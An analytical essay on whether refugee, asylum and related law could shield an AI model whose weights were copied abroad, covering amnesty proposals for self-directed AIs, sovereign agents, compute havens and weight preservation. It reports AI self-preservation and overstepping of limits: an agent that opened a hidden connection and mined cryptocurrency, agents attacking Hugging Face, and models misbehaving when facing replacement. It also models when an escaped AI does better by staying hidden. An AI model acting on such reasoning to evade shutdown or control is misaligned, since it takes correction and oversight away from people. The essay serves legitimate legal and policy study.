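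Such disagreements can become serious, as they did over slavery in the United States. Dred Scott, an enslaved man, had lived in parts of the country where slavery was illegal, and he sued for his freedom in Missouri. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1857, and its decision helped bring about the Civil War.

One country could recognise a model as a person while American law still treated its weights as the developer's property. If a copy reached that country without permission, the developer could ask a local court to order the copy deleted as stolen property, and the judge would have to treat this as a request to kill a person. The judge could refuse, but the ruling would protect only the copies in that country, and those would run only as long as somebody there supplied the chips.

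## What refugee and asylum law would require of an AI model

A judge who refused to order a stolen model deleted would need a legal reason, and might look for one in refugee law, which stops states from handing people over to governments that want to harm them. Hardly anyone has worked out how that law would apply to an AI model, and no state, court or UN body appears to have proposed refugee status for one.

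The closest attempt is *Do Androids Dream of Asylum?* (Kathrani, 2018), a review of the *Blade Runner* films. Kathrani, a legal scholar, considers how a replicant, one of the films' artificial humans, would fare when applying for refugee status. He thinks that as long as people see replicants as objects, they would do no better than human refugees, who often struggle to get protection. The short review does not go through the legal definition of a refugee.

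*The Fugitive Model*, an essay from Global Drafts, imagines a state hosting an AI agent that others want to shut down, so that deleting it would cause a diplomatic incident. The essay relies on company law rather than refugee law, and concedes that no state has taken steps toward doing this.

Alexander and colleagues discuss the 1951 Refugee Convention only as a precedent for agreeing on a difficult definition. Its drafters disagreed about whether a refugee had to fear persecution, yet they settled on a text that has lasted 75 years. Alexander and colleagues hope that states could likewise agree on which AI systems are persons. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the drafters were choosing among human beings. They also reached agreement partly by covering only people who had fled because of events before 1951, a limit that a 1967 protocol removed.

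Most writing on AI and refugees concerns software that helps officials judge people's claims. Britain's Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, and its experts checked only 0.3% of the case summaries produced between April and July. Johari (2026) argues that refugee law already requires authorities to follow fair procedures when they use such tools. Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees* (2026) describes the AI strategy of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, as a plan for the agency's own work.

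### A model copied from state A to state B

Suppose a company in state A trains a closed model. An employee copies the weights without permission to rented servers in state B, where the model keeps answering questions. The company asks a court in B to order the copy deleted, and A's government supports the request. Before the court rules, a lawyer in B applies for refugee status on the model's behalf.

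This section assumes that both states have joined the 1951 Convention and its 1967 Protocol. The assumption favors the model, because Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have joined neither, and they host or plan much of the new computing capacity outside the United States and China.

| Part of the refugee definition | Result for the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
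| A person | Fails outright | The Convention protects human beings |
| Outside the country of nationality or, without one, of former habitual residence | Could be met | The copy is in B, and the model used to run in A |
| A well-founded fear | Fails on present facts | The danger is real, but nobody can show that the model fears it |
| Persecution | Fails on present facts | Deletion violates no right that the law gives a model |
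| One of five grounds | Fails on present facts | A wants stolen property destroyed, though another state might have a political motive |
| No protection at home | Could be met | A's own government demands the deletion |

B's officials could reject the application on the first point alone. The other points would matter if a state ever decided to treat some AI systems as persons, because its officials would then have to apply the rest of the definition.

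#### A person

The Convention covers "any person" who meets its conditions but does not define "person". Courts interpret a treaty's words by their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The Convention's preamble refers to the rights of human beings, and its later articles deal with marriage, schooling and religious practice. A company is a legal person in most countries, but it cannot be a refugee, so B could not solve the problem by giving the model a status like a company's.

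The lawyer could reply that courts have read the Convention more broadly over time. In 1999, Britain's House of Lords held that women in Pakistan could qualify as a persecuted social group, although the drafters had not listed sex as a ground. But that ruling extended protection to more human beings and did not change who counts as a person.

A court might not hear the argument, because the lawyer needs a client the law recognizes as a person. In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court rejected a request to free five elephants from a zoo, holding that only a person can use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention.

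#### Outside the home country

No state considers the model its national, so the Refugee Convention's rule for people without a nationality would apply. Under that rule, a person must be outside the country where they used to live. For the model, that would be country A, where it ran before someone copied it.

Commercial models often run in several countries at once, which makes this harder. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held in 1998 that a stateless person who has lived in several countries is a refugee only if they fear persecution in one of them and cannot return to any of the others. If the company also ran the model in Japan, and Japan did not object, B could reject the claim. A copy still in A could not apply, even if its weights were identical to those of the copy in B, because a refugee must have left the country.

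#### A well-founded fear

The danger need not be likely. The US Supreme Court suggested in 1987 that a one-in-ten chance of persecution could be enough. In the hypothetical case, A has openly demanded deletion, so the danger to the copy in B is clear.

Whether the model must also feel afraid depends on the country. Canadian courts require a claimant to be afraid and to have good reason to be. UNHCR's handbook lets officials presume that a child shares its parents' fear. The refugee scholar James Hathaway argues that "fear" in the Convention means only that someone expects danger, whatever their emotions. A model might satisfy his test by assessing the risk correctly. Its own statements would be poor evidence of fear under the Canadian test, because a developer can train a model to express or deny fear.

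Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, opposes giving models such protection. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that the evidence does not justify treating them as if they had feelings or rights, and that doing so would make AI harder to contain.

The one-in-ten test also gives odd results for software. Suppose four copies of the model each face an independent 50% chance of deletion. Every copy is in serious danger, but the chance of losing all four is only

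0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Officials would have to decide whether the applicant was one copy or the model as a whole.

#### Persecution

The Convention does not define persecution. EU law requires a severe violation of basic human rights, such as killing a person. Deleting a model would qualify only if the law gave the model a right to exist, which no state's law does.

The company might instead offer to keep the model but retrain it, changing its weights so that it behaved more safely. In *Pitcherskaia v. INS* (1997), which involved a Russian woman whom the authorities had threatened with forced psychiatric treatment for being a lesbian, a US appeals court held that such treatment could be persecution even if the officials meant to cure her. If a model were a person, the company's good intentions would therefore not rule out persecution. A court would have to decide whether the retraining was more like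 education or forced treatment, and human cases would offer little guidance.

#### One of the five grounds

A refugee must fear persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The company in A wants the copy deleted because an employee took it without permission, which is not one of these grounds. Governments may enforce ordinary laws against theft, and someone who flees only to avoid prosecution is not a refugee.

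The lawyer could argue that AI systems are a social group, since a model cannot stop being an AI system. But for this ground to apply, a government would have to destroy AI systems simply for being AI systems. A is deleting this copy for a different reason, and it leaves the company's other models alone. A ban on large models under a compute treaty would come closer to meeting the test, although it would still target what the models can do.

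Political opinion is a more plausible ground for persecution. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". A government might, for example, order a model deleted for truthfully answering questions about a massacre. Under EU law, a persecutor only has to believe that the victim holds an opinion, so the model's lawyer would not have to prove that the model had any beliefs. But if the government was trying to silence the developer or keep readers uninformed, the model would not be the one persecuted.

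#### No protection at home

Refugee status substitutes for the protection that a person's own country fails to provide. The persecutor need not be a government. In *Ward* (1993), Canada's Supreme Court held that a man who had fled an Irish armed group could be a refugee if the state was unable to protect him, even if it had no part in the threat.

In the invented case, A's government wants the model deleted, and A's courts would refuse to hear the model because it has no standing there. The model would fairly easily meet this part of the definition, but only because A treats it as an object, and it is also an object under B's present law.

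### Statelessness

An AI model does not qualify as stateless under the 1954 Convention Relating to the Status of Stateless Persons, because the definition covers only a person whom no state considers its national under its law. A model could easily show that it has no nationality, since every government would readily confirm that the model was not its citizen, while human applicants can spend years collecting such proof from embassies. But lacking a nationality is not enough to meet the definition, since objects such as cars also lack one.

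Tucker (2025) writes in *We Need to Start Talking About Artificial Intelligence and Statelessness* that researchers have said little even about how AI affects stateless people, although states increasingly use AI to verify identity and control borders.

Recognition as stateless would help the model less than refugee status. The 1954 Convention provides for identity papers and limits expulsion, but it contains no rule against return to persecution and would not prevent deletion. A 1961 treaty requires its members to give nationality to someone born on their territory who would otherwise be stateless. If training counted as birth, A would have to make the model its citizen. However, the United States, where developers train many of the leading models, has joined neither treaty.

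### Return, torture and deletion

Non-refoulement is the central protection in refugee law. Article 33 of the 1951 Convention (reprinted in the AI & Human Rights Index) forbids states from returning a refugee "in any manner whatsoever" to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened on one of the Convention's five grounds. The rule also protects people awaiting a decision on their claims, because deporting them first could send refugees back to danger.

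Article 33 does not protect the model because the model is not a refugee. If B had recognised it as one, Article 33 would stop B from sending the weights to A. That would achieve very little, because the company still has the original and only wants B's copy deleted, which B could do without returning anything.

This gap rarely matters for human refugees because other laws forbid B from killing them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as Kathrani notes, protects the right to life of "every human being", which excludes models. A model with refugee status would therefore need a separate rule against deletion. Non-refoulement alone would be enough to protect it only if A had destroyed its own copies and B planned to hand over the last one.

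Even a recognised refugee can lose the protection of Article 33 if there are reasonable grounds to consider them a danger to the host country's security. If the model could help people break into computers or make weapons, B's security officials would probably rely on this exception.

Article 3 of the Convention against Torture forbids a state to send any person to another state where there are substantial grounds to believe they would be in danger of torture, whatever they have done and whichever group they belong to. This removes two of the model's difficulties, the Refugee Convention's five grounds and its security exception, but adds another, because torture means severe pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally, with the involvement of a public official. The definition excludes suffering that comes only from lawful punishment.

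A claim under the torture rule also fails, because the model is not a person. Even if the law made it one, the claim would fail on present facts, since there is no accepted evidence that any current model can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think some future digital minds might be sentient, but warn against simply applying human norms to them. For example, if a model could suffer, deleting it might cause no pain, while years of hostile experiments might cause a great deal. The torture rule would then matter more for what A planned to do with the model than for whether A planned to delete it.

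### Crimes that exclude a refugee

Article 1F of the Refugee Convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to think they have committed certain crimes, even if they have not been convicted. These include war crimes, crimes against humanity and serious non-political crimes committed abroad before they entered the country of refuge. Canada's Supreme Court said in 2014 that a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years or more would generally count as serious.

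In the invented case the employee copied the weights, so the model has done nothing that could exclude it. It would be different if the model had copied itself. Global Drafts describes ROME, an experimental Alibaba agent that, without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency. The essay calls ROME a fugitive but does not report that the agent copied its weights to another machine.

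Leaving a country without permission does not exclude a person from refugee status. The Refugee Convention also protects refugees from punishment for illegal entry if they come directly from danger, report promptly to the authorities and show good cause. If the same rules covered a future AI model, copying itself to country B without permission might not count against it, but breaking into a hospital's computers on the way probably would.

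Exclusion from refugee status cannot currently apply to an AI model for the same reason that the status itself cannot, which is that the law treats the model as a thing, and a thing cannot commit a crime. Officials could exclude a model only if the law treated it as a person capable of guilt and they had evidence that it had acted with intent.

A person excluded from refugee status under Article 1F can still rely on the ban on return to torture, so some countries host people whom they will neither recognise as refugees nor remove. B might be in the same position with a dangerous model, but it could switch off the servers and keep the weights. Refugee law does not forgive past crimes, whereas the *Model Amnesty Project* proposes an amnesty for independent AI systems that agree to obey the law.

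### Asylum as a state's choice

Refugee status depends on whether a person meets a treaty's definition, and a state must respect that status if they do, but the state grants asylum by its own authority. So a state that rejects a refugee claim may still let the applicant stay. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to seek and to enjoy" asylum from persecution, but no right to be granted it.

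The UN General Assembly set out this position in its 1967 Declaration on Territorial Asylum. A state that grants asylum judges the grounds itself, and other states are to respect its decision. The preamble adds that granting asylum is a peaceful and humanitarian act that no other state can regard as unfriendly. The declaration is not binding. Governments met in Geneva in 1977 to turn its principles into a treaty but could not agree on one.

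#### Servers in an embassy

The International Court of Justice explained in its 1950 *Asylum* case why the place of refuge matters. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader, had taken refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima after a failed rebellion. Colombia claimed it could decide on its own that his alleged offence was political, and that Peru then had to let him leave safely.

The Court rejected both claims. A state that shelters someone on its own territory already has authority over that person, but an embassy that shelters someone from the local police removes that person from the host state's authority. This requires a specific legal basis, which Colombia could not show. In 1951, however, the Court held that Colombia did not have to hand him over, and he stayed in the embassy until 1954.

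The same distinction would apply to a model. If the servers are in B, B can refuse A's demand without interfering in A's territory. If B's diplomats run the copy in their embassy in A's capital, they have no general right to protect it. But A's police may not enter the embassy to remove it, so the model would be stuck there, much as Haya de la Torre was.

The embassy could probably house the hardware. The hypothetical model with 400 billion weights fits on two ordinary servers with eight H100s each, which together draw about 20 kilowatts at full load. Haya de la Torre needed only food and a room, but diplomats sheltering the model would depend on A for electricity and for permission to bring in spare parts.

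#### Whether a state could grant asylum to a thing

B can shelter an object. During the Taliban's first period in power, a museum in the Swiss village of Bubendorf began to collect threatened Afghan cultural objects, and returned them to Kabul in 2007. A Swiss law of 2014 allows the government to offer refuge to other countries' endangered cultural property. But this requires an agreement with the state the property comes from, and in the invented case that state, A, wants the object destroyed.

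B's parliament could go further and forbid anyone to delete the model. Calling this asylum would not give it the legal effects of asylum, because the 1967 declaration covers persons. A would not have to respect B's decision and could treat it as an unfriendly act. The company could accuse B of helping a thief, and A could complain to the World Trade Organization that B was not protecting trade secrets.

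B would therefore have the power to protect the model but would have to bear the consequences, which could include losing its supply of chips from A. If B's parliament withdrew that protection, the model would have no right to object.

### What climate displacement shows about widening the definition

For years, people whose homes are threatened by climate change have tried to qualify as refugees. Ioane Teitiota moved from the Pacific island state of Kiribati to New Zealand in 2007 and later applied for refugee status. He argued that rising seas, polluted water and violent disputes over land made Kiribati unsafe.

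New Zealand's courts accepted that Kiribati faced serious environmental problems, but did not consider Ioane Teitiota a refugee. The sea threatened everybody there, whatever their race, religion or opinions, and nobody was persecuting him. His lawyers argued that the countries responsible for climate change were the persecutors. The High Court pointed out in 2013 that refugees normally flee their persecutors, whereas he was seeking refuge in one of the countries he blamed. It thought that widening the Refugee Convention was a task for legislatures. New Zealand deported him in 2015.

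Teitiota then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In *Teitiota v New Zealand*, published in January 2020, the committee found no violation, partly because Kiribati might still have 10 to 15 years to protect its people. One of the two dissenting members compared the deportation to forcing a drowning person back onto a sinking ship. The committee did accept, however, that the effects of climate change could one day make sending someone back a violation of the right to life.

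Climate claims thus made some progress through human rights law, while the refugee definition stayed the same. A model could not rely on the Covenant's right to life, because that right belongs to human beings. In one respect the model's claim is stronger than Teitiota's, since a known government wants to destroy that particular copy. But the model would have to establish that it is a person, which Teitiota did not have to do.

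A more ambitious argument relies on the Convention's wording for people without a nationality. In an article on climate displacement, Alexander and Simon, who later wrote *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* with a third author, argued that a stateless person who is unable to return home can be a refugee without fearing persecution. Britain's Court of Appeal had rejected this reading in 2000. If other courts accepted it, it could help people whose islands had disappeared, but it would not help the model, because nothing prevents a file from returning to A.

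Governments have used treaties to widen protection. Alexander and colleagues point out that African states adopted a convention in 1969 that also covers people fleeing war. A treaty that came into force in 2024 lets up to 280 people a year move to Australia from Tuvalu, another low-lying island state. A government that wanted to protect AI models would likewise do better to negotiate a new treaty than to hope that courts would extend the Refugee Convention.

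### Which duties could apply to a model

A new treaty could include a version of refugee law's duty not to return. Suppose State B held the only surviving copy of a medical model, and State A wanted it in order to adapt it to identify dissidents. B could promise not to hand over the weights in such cases. The promise would mainly protect the dissidents, and B could make it without believing that the model had interests of its own.

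A duty not to delete the weights would have to be separate from a duty not to return them, because returning a file and erasing it are different acts. It would not depend on personhood either. PRISM's *Heather Alexander*, a summary of a podcast interview, includes the idea that non-persons may still deserve legal protection. Animal cruelty laws already provide such protection, and officials enforce them on the animal's behalf. B could appoint a guardian for the weights and require a court order before anyone erased them.

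The refugee definition would be a poor basis for either duty. It covers only persons, which excludes every model, and its five grounds exclude most reasons for deleting one, such as theft, cost or danger. It is also written for applicants with one body, which is in either A or B. A treaty for models would have to specify which copies it protected and whether keeping one of them was enough.

Compute would remain a problem even then. The Refugee Convention entitles refugees staying lawfully in a country to the same public relief as its citizens. The nearest equivalent for a model would be time on chips, and B could promise that only while it had chips or could import them.

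## Amnesty, safe havens and preservation for AI models

An AI model could get some protection even if it cannot be a refugee. A government might promise not to delete it, a state might refuse requests to shut it down, or a developer might keep its weights. Only the last has happened so far.

### An amnesty for self-directed AI

The *Model Amnesty Project* is a proposal for dealing with a "self-directed" AI, meaning one that has become independent of its developer, has its own goals and wants to go on existing. Developers would still try to make AI systems obey people, and the amnesty would apply only if they failed. An AI would have to meet four conditions:

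- It can plan and act in the real world, pay for its compute by legal means, and fix its own software or pay somebody to do so.
- It possesses the code and tools it needs to run.
- It pursues goals other than obeying its designers.
- It has stated that it wants to continue existing.

The AI would have to reveal itself and show that it qualified. From then on it would have to obey the law, avoid goals that harm humanity, and accept limits on copying and improving itself. It would also have to cooperate with enforcement, for example by letting the authorities control its compute or pause it. In return, people would not turn it off or change its goals without its consent, and would keep its restrictions reasonable. The authorities would still shut down any self-directed AI they found in hiding.

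The main argument is that destroying every such system creates enemies unnecessarily. If discovery always meant deletion, an AI with harmless goals would have a reason to deceive people and to side with other hidden AIs. The reasoning resembles Salib and Goldstein's case for contract rights. An AI that came forward would also show developers early that their safeguards had failed. According to the proposal, such an AI would likely be weaker than the best models in company laboratories, because it would probably be a variant of one of them and would have far less compute.

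Britain tried a similar bargain with pirates. In September 1717, George I offered to pardon those who surrendered within a year, and hundreds did. Blackbeard accepted a pardon but soon went back to piracy, and a naval force killed him in November 1718. The offer was attractive partly because the navy was hunting those who refused it.

### Whether an AI would accept

Suppose a hidden AI counts running freely as worth 1 and running under the amnesty's restrictions as worth *a*. If it puts the chance that people will keep their promise at *q*, applying is worth *q* × *a*. If the chance of being caught is *p*, and capture means deletion, hiding is worth 1 − *p*. The AI does better by applying when

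q × a > 1 − p

With *a* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.9, applying is worth 0.54, so it is the AI's better choice only if the chance of capture exceeds 46%. If the AI thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their word (*q* = 0.5), the chance of capture must exceed 70%. Very capable systems would have the least reason to apply because they would be the hardest to catch, yet they are the ones people would most want to find.

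A government would therefore have to make its promise believable. The *Model Amnesty Project* would advertise the offer in advance. It adds that later models will learn from their training data how people treated the first applicant, which gives people a reason to treat it well. But the first applicant has no earlier case to go by. The forum post *Making deals with early schemers* adds that negotiating is riskier for an AI than for people, because people may learn the AI's secrets even if the talks fail. It suggests that companies promise to compensate the AI for this.

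An AI could not sue if people broke their promises to it. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that the company sign contracts with several people, who could sue it if it did not treat the AI as promised. A legislature could also appoint guardians with the right to sue, though a later legislature could repeal the law. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* argues that companies need some way to make offers that models can trust, because otherwise companies and models may end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off.

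One respondent to the amnesty proposal asked whether the AI could lobby, run for office, move between jurisdictions, persuade voters with superhuman skill or exploit legal loopholes. One answer is that the AI would probably face the same lobbying rules as a corporation, that it could not run for office because it would not be a natural person, and that legislators would work out the rest. This leaves the harder questions open. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, American corporations have been free to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising, so the rules for corporations would do little to restrain a system that could out-argue everybody else.

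The offer would also reward an AI for getting hold of its own code, which developers are trying to prevent. The developer of a stolen closed model would also object. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government must pay if it takes them. An American amnesty that let an AI keep a company's weights could therefore be expensive for the government. American politicians are also moving in the opposite direction. Quartz (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu cited the attack on Hugging Face when he proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that July.

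### Agents that nobody owns

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, expects "sovereign" AI agents that have no human owner and pay for their own compute. Their weights would not be in any single place where a person could shut them down. Ball distinguishes sovereign agents from "rogue" ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were rogue, because no human had approved their actions, but they were not sovereign. They did not copy their weights or try to obtain other compute, and the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, where somebody could have cut the power.

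Ball takes the idea of a self-sovereign agent from the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and her co-authors. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as one that works without human supervision, earns enough to cover its costs, can continue if one provider shuts it down, and adapts when conditions change. According to the paper, no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

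*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a partial example, Spore.fun. In this project, launched in 2024, AI agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and issue tokens to pay for their operation. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet only automates an agent's payments, and an operator can still shut down the model or the servers.

Ball considers sovereign agents inevitable, but thinks the cost of compute will limit their numbers. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, one copy of the hypothetical model with 400 billion weights would have to earn

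10 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $175,000

a year to keep ten H100s running all the time. An agent could use a smaller model, but that would probably reduce what it could earn.

Ball opposes a complete ban because it would push agents that might have worked legally into crime, much as the American war on drugs made some problems of the drug trade worse. He wants every agent to have a permanent identifier so that authorities can exclude criminal agents from legal business and freeze their money. This offers agents less than the amnesty does, because they could trade but would have no promise that they won't be switched off.

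Qu and colleagues discuss giving AI agents limited legal personality for a similar purpose. Courts could seize an agent's funds, while people who helped deploy it would remain liable. Both plans require officials to know which agent did what. *How to Count AIs* notes that what seems to be one agent today is often several instances of different models. Ball suggests identifying either each agent or its whole model family. Identifying only the family would make it possible to punish every independent copy of a model for crimes that some of them committed.

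### Why a state might host a model

Global Drafts predicts that some states will become "compute havens", competing for investment by letting autonomous agents own property and make contracts. The essay cites the Law Commission for England and Wales, which in 2025 described legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" for cases where nobody can be held liable.

Such havens could start the way open shipping registers did. In 1922 the American owners of two passenger liners moved them to Panama's register so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened a register to foreign owners in 1948, with American help. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now make up more than 40% of the world's carrying capacity. The owners got lighter rules and lower taxes, while the three states collected fees for little work.

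A state could sell registration to AI agents almost as cheaply as it does to ships, but American officials could still switch off an agent running on chips in Virginia. To protect the model itself, the haven would need its own data centre, which makes the comparison with shipping much weaker. An ordinary tenant would pay the same rent for the chips without causing a diplomatic dispute. Taxes might not bring in much either, because Ball expects competition between agents to push the pay for routine online work down to about what their compute costs. From 2000, the company HavenCo tried to sell protection from other states' laws by renting out servers on Sealand, a disused sea fort off the English coast whose occupants claim it is a state. It closed in 2008 after attracting few customers.

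States have more reason to shelter a stolen model for its capabilities than for the money it could earn. A state that could never train a frontier model might get one this way, and could run it on two ordinary servers for its own research or intelligence work.

The host could also use the model as leverage by offering to shut it down in return for an end to sanctions or a supply of chips. Such disputes do not always harm the host much. When Russia gave Edward Snowden asylum in August 2013, President Obama cancelled a summit with Vladimir Putin, but Russia kept Snowden. Hosting a model carries an extra risk, however, because the host might not be able to control it.

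### How other states could respond

Other states do not need the haven's consent to act within their own territory. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports, whatever flag they flew, and to detain dangerous ones. The US government put similar pressure on tax havens with a 2010 law that requires foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Even Swiss banks, known for secrecy, complied. Both measures worked because shipowners needed European ports and banks needed American payments.

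A haven for AI would need chips. The US government could refuse export licences, and under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, states outside it would get no AI chips. These restrictions would prevent the haven from running thousands of copies of a model, but would do little to stop it from running one copy on two servers that were already there. Spare parts for so few machines would also be easy to smuggle.

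Foreign governments could order their network operators to block the haven's data centre. That would stop the model from serving foreign customers or attacking foreign computers directly, though the haven could still use the model at home and might route its traffic through another country. Cutting off the whole state would be more effective but would also hurt its hospitals, banks and ordinary residents.

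Financial sanctions could deter the people who supply the data centre, but they are harder to apply to software that nobody owns. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not block the parts that nobody could change or control, because the sanctions law covers property and nobody owned those parts. An AI agent that nobody owns might raise the same problem, but the Treasury could still sanction the company that rented it the chips.

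Legal requests depend most on the haven's goodwill. Extradition applies only to persons. Under the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a member can ask another to preserve and seize computer data, but the other may refuse if it thinks complying would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. A government that had deliberately taken in the model would probably refuse on those grounds.

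### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic made the clearest promise to preserve models in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025). It promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly within the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

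Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights include the interests of users and researchers, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. It also cites safety, because some Claude models misbehaved in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A model that expects its developer to keep its weights may have less reason to resist replacement. The amnesty follows the same reasoning, but a model would have to escape before benefiting from it.

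Anthropic will also interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, though it does not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had become attached to particular models. The company then published a support page for those users.

A developer can keep a model's weights without keeping the model running. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying users. Anthropic does not promise this for other models, because the cost rises with each one it serves. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the hypothetical model's 800 gigabytes would cost about $190 a year, or roughly a thousandth of the cost of running it continuously.

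It is unclear who could enforce the promise. The model cannot sue, and a public statement does not normally create a contract with users. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, but it would probably need to show that the promise mattered to customers. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a court could sell the weights to pay its creditors, and the buyer would have made no such promise. Anthropic says in its constitution for its Claude models that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even after the company ceases to exist. It could strengthen this commitment by giving copies to an independent archive under a contract that the archive could enforce.

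### When a treaty requires deletion

The constitution also makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. A compute agreement could create that duty. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires its members to delete any model that breaks the limit. Inspectors find that a company in one member state has secretly trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The other members want the model deleted, because anyone who kept the weights would keep the benefit of the violation. But the state has an amnesty law, and the model has qualified under it.

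Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state could not use that law to justify breaking the treaty. If it had instead promised protection in a separate treaty with other states, it would be bound by both treaties and would have to break one.

A treaty could avoid much of this conflict by requiring members to prevent anyone from using the model, which does not always require deleting it. *Article IV* of a draft treaty, published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, already includes some of the necessary powers. Under it, an international body could order a pause in training and ask for copies of the model, including the finished version. A treaty could also let that body store one copy and require members to delete the others.

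| What happens to the model | Can anyone use it? | Promise to keep the weights | Promise not to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members delete every copy | Not unless they missed one | Violated | Violated |
| Members seal one copy and delete the rest | Only if the seal fails or they missed a copy | Kept | Violated, unless it allows a long pause |
| Inspectors let it run for approved work | Yes | Kept | Kept |

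Governments have long stored the smallpox virus in a similar way. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official stores, now in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Russia. The WHO inspects both and must approve research on the live virus. Its member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the last stocks. In 2014, staff at a US government research campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of the virus that had been missing from the official list for decades.

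For a model, the international body could encrypt the weights, keep them on a machine with no network connection and split the key into five parts, so that any three of five states would have to agree before anyone could open the file. Inspectors could check a short digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, which would change if anybody altered it. They could not tell from this whether somebody had copied it, however, and a thief who had the file and enough parts of the key would have a working model. If the chance of such a theft were 0.5% a year, the chance over fifty years would be

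1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Members might reasonably refuse to risk storing a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. For less dangerous models, storage has the advantage of being reversible, since somebody could run a model again if researchers later found good evidence that it had interests of its own.

The protected status would have to match the treaty from the start. A law could promise to keep one copy of the weights without giving the model a right to run, and set dates for reviewing whether to keep it in storage. The *Model Amnesty Project* already lets the authorities pause an AI, but a pause of fifty years would make its promise not to turn the AI off nearly worthless. An AI that wanted to keep working towards its goals might consider sealed storage little better than deletion. For such an AI, *a* in the earlier calculation would fall close to zero, so it would do better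 to stay hidden.
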